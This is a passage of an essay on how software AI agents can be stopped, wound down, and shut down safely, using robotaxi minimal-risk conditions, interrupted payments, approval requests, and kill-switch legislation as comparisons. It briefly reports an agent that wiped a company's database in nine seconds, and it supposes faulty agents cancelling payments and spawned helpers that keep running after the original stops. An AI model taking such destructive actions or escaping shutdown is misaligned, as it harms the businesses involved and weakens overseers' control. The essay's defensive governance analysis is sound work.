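*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes rolling the system back to a stable state as a direct equivalent of the minimal risk condition. This is too narrow, because rolling back isn't always possible or safe.

Goujon's example of a payment service with a newly discovered security flaw works better. The target state is that the threat is isolated, payments continue without the vulnerable function, the evidence is saved and an audit report exists. This describes what must be true at the end, and leaves open whether the system gets there by returning to an earlier state, moving to a new one or handing over to something else.

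*AGENTSAFE* (2025) suggests a more general fallback, in which an agent that behaves abnormally may only read or search. This is a reasonable default for an agent that answers questions, but for the shop's agent it is closer to a car stopping in its lane, because it leaves the records half-moved and the refunds still scheduled.

There may be no single default safe state. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes a stopping procedure in which the safe state varies by sector. The procedure would block a dangerous action immediately. Medical devices and industrial machinery would then switch to a tested backup controller or a restricted mode instead of losing power.

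Software has no agreed equivalent of the road shoulder, which is useful because it is there before any particular car needs it and every vehicle can use it. The nearest equivalents in software are also part of the agent's surroundings. Banks can void fraudulent transactions, and social media companies can take down posts. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes building similar ways to undo an agent's actions in other fields, but warns that checking and approving the requests could take a lot of work.

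People don't agree on which actions can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools that agents use into five classes of reversibility. For 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared, the class implied by the tool's own labels differed from the paper's. A reviewer, working with AI, approved ratings for 148 tools, and only 75 of those ratings matched the original classification. Until people agree on such classes, each task needs its own written end state.

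### A payment interrupted halfway

Smith's attainable and expected conditions are useful here too. Suppose the shop owes a supplier £900. Its agent sends the payment instruction to the bank, but loses access to the bank before it can receive confirmation and mark the invoice as paid. The supplier may already have been paid, in which case paying again would cost the shop another £900.

The best the agent can now do is to record that the outcome is unknown, avoid trying again and alert the owner. That is its attainable state. The expected state ignores the agent's own limitations but allows for those of everything around it, so it depends on why the agent lost access:

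| Cause | Attainable state | Expected state |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's systems are down for everyone | Outcome recorded as unknown, owner alerted | The same |
| The owner has withdrawn the agent's access | The same | The same, but the owner still has to settle the payment |
| The agent's password expired and its designers had not provided for renewal | The same | Payment either completed and recorded, or cancelled |

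A rough test of whether an agent has failed is whether a competent bookkeeper with the same accounts could have finished the payment. A bookkeeper couldn't have finished it during a bank outage or after losing permission, but would have logged in again when a session expired. An agent that left the payment unfinished because its session expired has therefore failed, even if it made the best of its situation.

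As with cars, the agent's supplier has a reason to define the boundary of its system in its own favour. It could claim that passwords belong to the bank's system, so that every loss of access is somebody else's fault. The declared end state should therefore also specify who renews the agent's access.

The comparison with cars fails when an agent loses its credentials, because it also loses the means to tidy up. A driverless car that loses its radio link still controls its own brakes. Goujon would give agents a limited right to act, authorised in advance, when the system that grants permissions is unavailable. The shop could then let the agent check on payments it has already sent, but not send new ones.

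If the owner withdrew an agent's access out of suspicion, letting it keep even the right to cancel payments would be risky, because a faulty agent might cancel the staff's wages. It is better to leave cancelling to a separate program or a person.

### Winding down and asking for approval

Shavit and colleagues want users to be able to start a graceful shutdown at any time, either of the whole agent or of one category of action, such as payments. Their example is an agent arranging a meeting for five people that has sent only two invitations when somebody stops it. They suggest that the agent prepare a fallback in advance, such as a script that tells the two guests the meeting may not take place.

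The script is close to a minimal risk manoeuvre, and it works even if the agent crashes. But it is itself a queued action, so if the agent finishes normally and nothing cancels the script, all five guests will expect a meeting and two will be told it may be off. Shavit and colleagues also concede that a complicated job might need another agent to wind it down.

A wind-down procedure has to be tested like any other software. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls for testing the procedure that reverses an agent's own update, and for the system to identify irreversible effects before enabling the update. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that switching to a restricted mode must not create a new hazard, and that returning to normal requires evidence that the original problem is gone. ISO and the EU have similar rules about restarting a stopped car.

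Human approval of a software agent's actions resembles remote assistance for vehicles and has the same weaknesses. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) lists the conditions for safe remote assistance. The machine has to recognise an unusual situation, reduce the risk and call for help over a reliable connection. A skilled person then has to be available, understand what is going on and have the authority to act.

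On 12 January 2026, a robotaxi in Austin, Texas, sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether a school bus with active signals was in view. The remote assistant answered no, and the car drove past the stopped bus. The shop's owner could make a similar mistake if the agent's request read only "Refund £50 to this customer?" and left out the two refunds the customer had already received.

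Koopman thinks remote assistants and their employers should be accountable, but only to the extent that they avoidably contributed to the harm. By that standard, whoever designed the shop's approval request would deserve more blame than the owner who clicked on it.

Too many requests are also a problem, because people who have to approve everything soon stop reading. Asking only about actions that are hard to undo would help. Waghmare and Sufi tested such a rule on recorded runs. It held back the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace, though that is a small sample, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that separated reading from writing. It added only nine requests across 1,209 harmless runs.

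Staffing is harder to fix. Shavit and colleagues imagine a lender whose chatbots fail on 1% of loan applications, which a few employees handle instead. If the lender receives 10,000 applications a day, the staff handle 100. If a shared fault stops every chatbot, they face all 10,000, or 100 times their usual work. San Francisco's blackout increased the workload of Waymo's remote assistants in much the same way. But a delayed loan application doesn't block a fire engine, as a stopped robotaxi can, so the lender can often let the queue grow when a robotaxi company can't.

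### Orders to leave a system

California's emergency officials can order a fleet out of an area, and the owner of a computer system might want to do the same with agents. Suppose a hospital group needs to repair its appointment system while hundreds of patients' agents are using it. Blocking them all at once might leave appointments reserved for patients who never confirmed them. If the group instead ordered the agents to leave, each would complete or cancel its current booking, log out and stay away until the repair was finished.

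In one way this would be easier than clearing a street, because the hospital could see from its own records whether every agent had left and block any that remained after two minutes.

But the order has to reach someone who can carry it out, and Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had broken in. Shavit and colleagues suggest that each agent carry an identifier linked to its user, which other parties could demand before a payment or an exchange of private data. They would keep the identifier optional for many other uses, to limit surveillance. They also want more than one party to be able to stop an agent, including the company that deploys it and the operator of the data centre where it runs.

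Such a power could be abused to interfere with harmless agents. To limit abuse, an order could name a single system and expire after a set time, much like California's geofencing messages.

Some lawmakers want a much broader power. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require developers of powerful AI systems to be able to shut them down (Goryachev, 2026, *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*). Goryachev also reports that OpenAI currently gives staff 30 minutes to check whether an alert about a severely misaligned model is genuine. The company is working towards automatic shutdown, according to the article.

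A thirty-minute wait may be reasonable before shutting down a model that millions of people use, but it is too long to prevent damage like that done by an agent that reportedly wiped a company's database in nine seconds. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) would require overseers to be able to detect and stop any safety-relevant action faster than the AI system can carry it out, so a deletion that fast would need approval beforehand.

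### Reports of failed stops

A regulator that waited for complaints about software agents would hear mainly about the worst cases, because people can easily see a robotaxi stuck in a lane but not a database left half-moved when an agent stops.

As with vehicle immobilizations, the duty to report an agent's stop should not depend on harm. A company could report any stop after which the agent still took an action or a person had to repair its work. This would be narrower than reporting every stop, most of which are routine.

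The most useful measurements would be how long an agent's actions keep taking effect after it is told to stop, and how long it takes people to finish cleaning up. The procedure in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* records when a system detected a violation, when it blocked the action, when it reached a safe state and who approved the restart. Suppose the shop's owner stops the agent at 2 pm, its last action takes effect 20 seconds later, and the staff finish sorting out the records at 4:30 pm. The 20 seconds measure how well the switch works. The two and a half hours correspond to the minutes a car spends blocking a lane, and a company that reported only the first figure would look much better than it should.

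These times have to come from logs that the agent can't alter and that show when an action ended, which Joshi's harness recorded incorrectly.

### Copies, dependants and rehearsals

A car is one object in one place, but an agent can start other agents. If it starts five helpers and each of them starts five more, there are 31 programs, and ending the original leaves 30 running. Shavit and colleagues would require that the original user be able to shut down all of them. Attaching the end state to the job instead of the program would help. Every helper and scheduled action could carry the job's number, and other systems could refuse any request with that number once the owner had closed the job.

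Without a rule like this, an owner may not know what is still running. Cummings, a former US Navy pilot, saw accidents caused by miscommunication between pilot and computer. "You're not sure who's in control," she said in a *Physics Today* Q&A (2026).

Like copies of a software agent, robotaxis in a fleet run the same software, and *Open Questions in Physical AI Safety* warns that robots that share a model can all fail in the same way at the same moment. The DMV's freeway restriction on Waymo covered every car under the company's permits. A regulator could likewise restrict every agent that uses a particular model, if it knew which agents those were.

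Dependence on the agent is a more serious difference. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) points out that the minimal risk condition assumes less movement means less risk. This is often true of a car, and a stranded passenger can usually find another car. But if an agent has been dispatching ambulances for a year, the staff who used to do it may have left. Shavit and colleagues compare the extreme case to the banking system or the electricity grid, which nobody can shut down without great harm.

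*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* would forbid a company to let such dependence grow until it can't safely shut the system down. A company already in that position would have to restore its ability to do so before the system could continue with any safety-relevant work. Vehicle regulation offers little help here, but a company could test whether a shutdown is still safe by switching the agent off for an hour every few months, at a quiet time and with notice. If the ambulance service can't manage that hour, it needs more trained staff more urgently than a better switch.

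Software's clearest advantage over cars is that its stops can be rehearsed more thoroughly. *Open Questions in Physical AI Safety* argues that software safety methods rely on tools such as dry runs, which give only estimates in the physical world. No manufacturer can test a stop at every point on every motorway, but the shop can copy both of its databases, stop the agent after each of its 13 batches and check each time that customers can still log in.

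The advantage has limits. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with files and databases, whether they could recover from a change depended on what they had saved beforehand and what had changed since, so a rehearsal on yesterday's copy may not hold for today's data. The shop also can't copy its bank, so it would have to test the interrupted payment with a real one, perhaps by sending a supplier £1 and cutting off the agent's access before the confirmation arrives.
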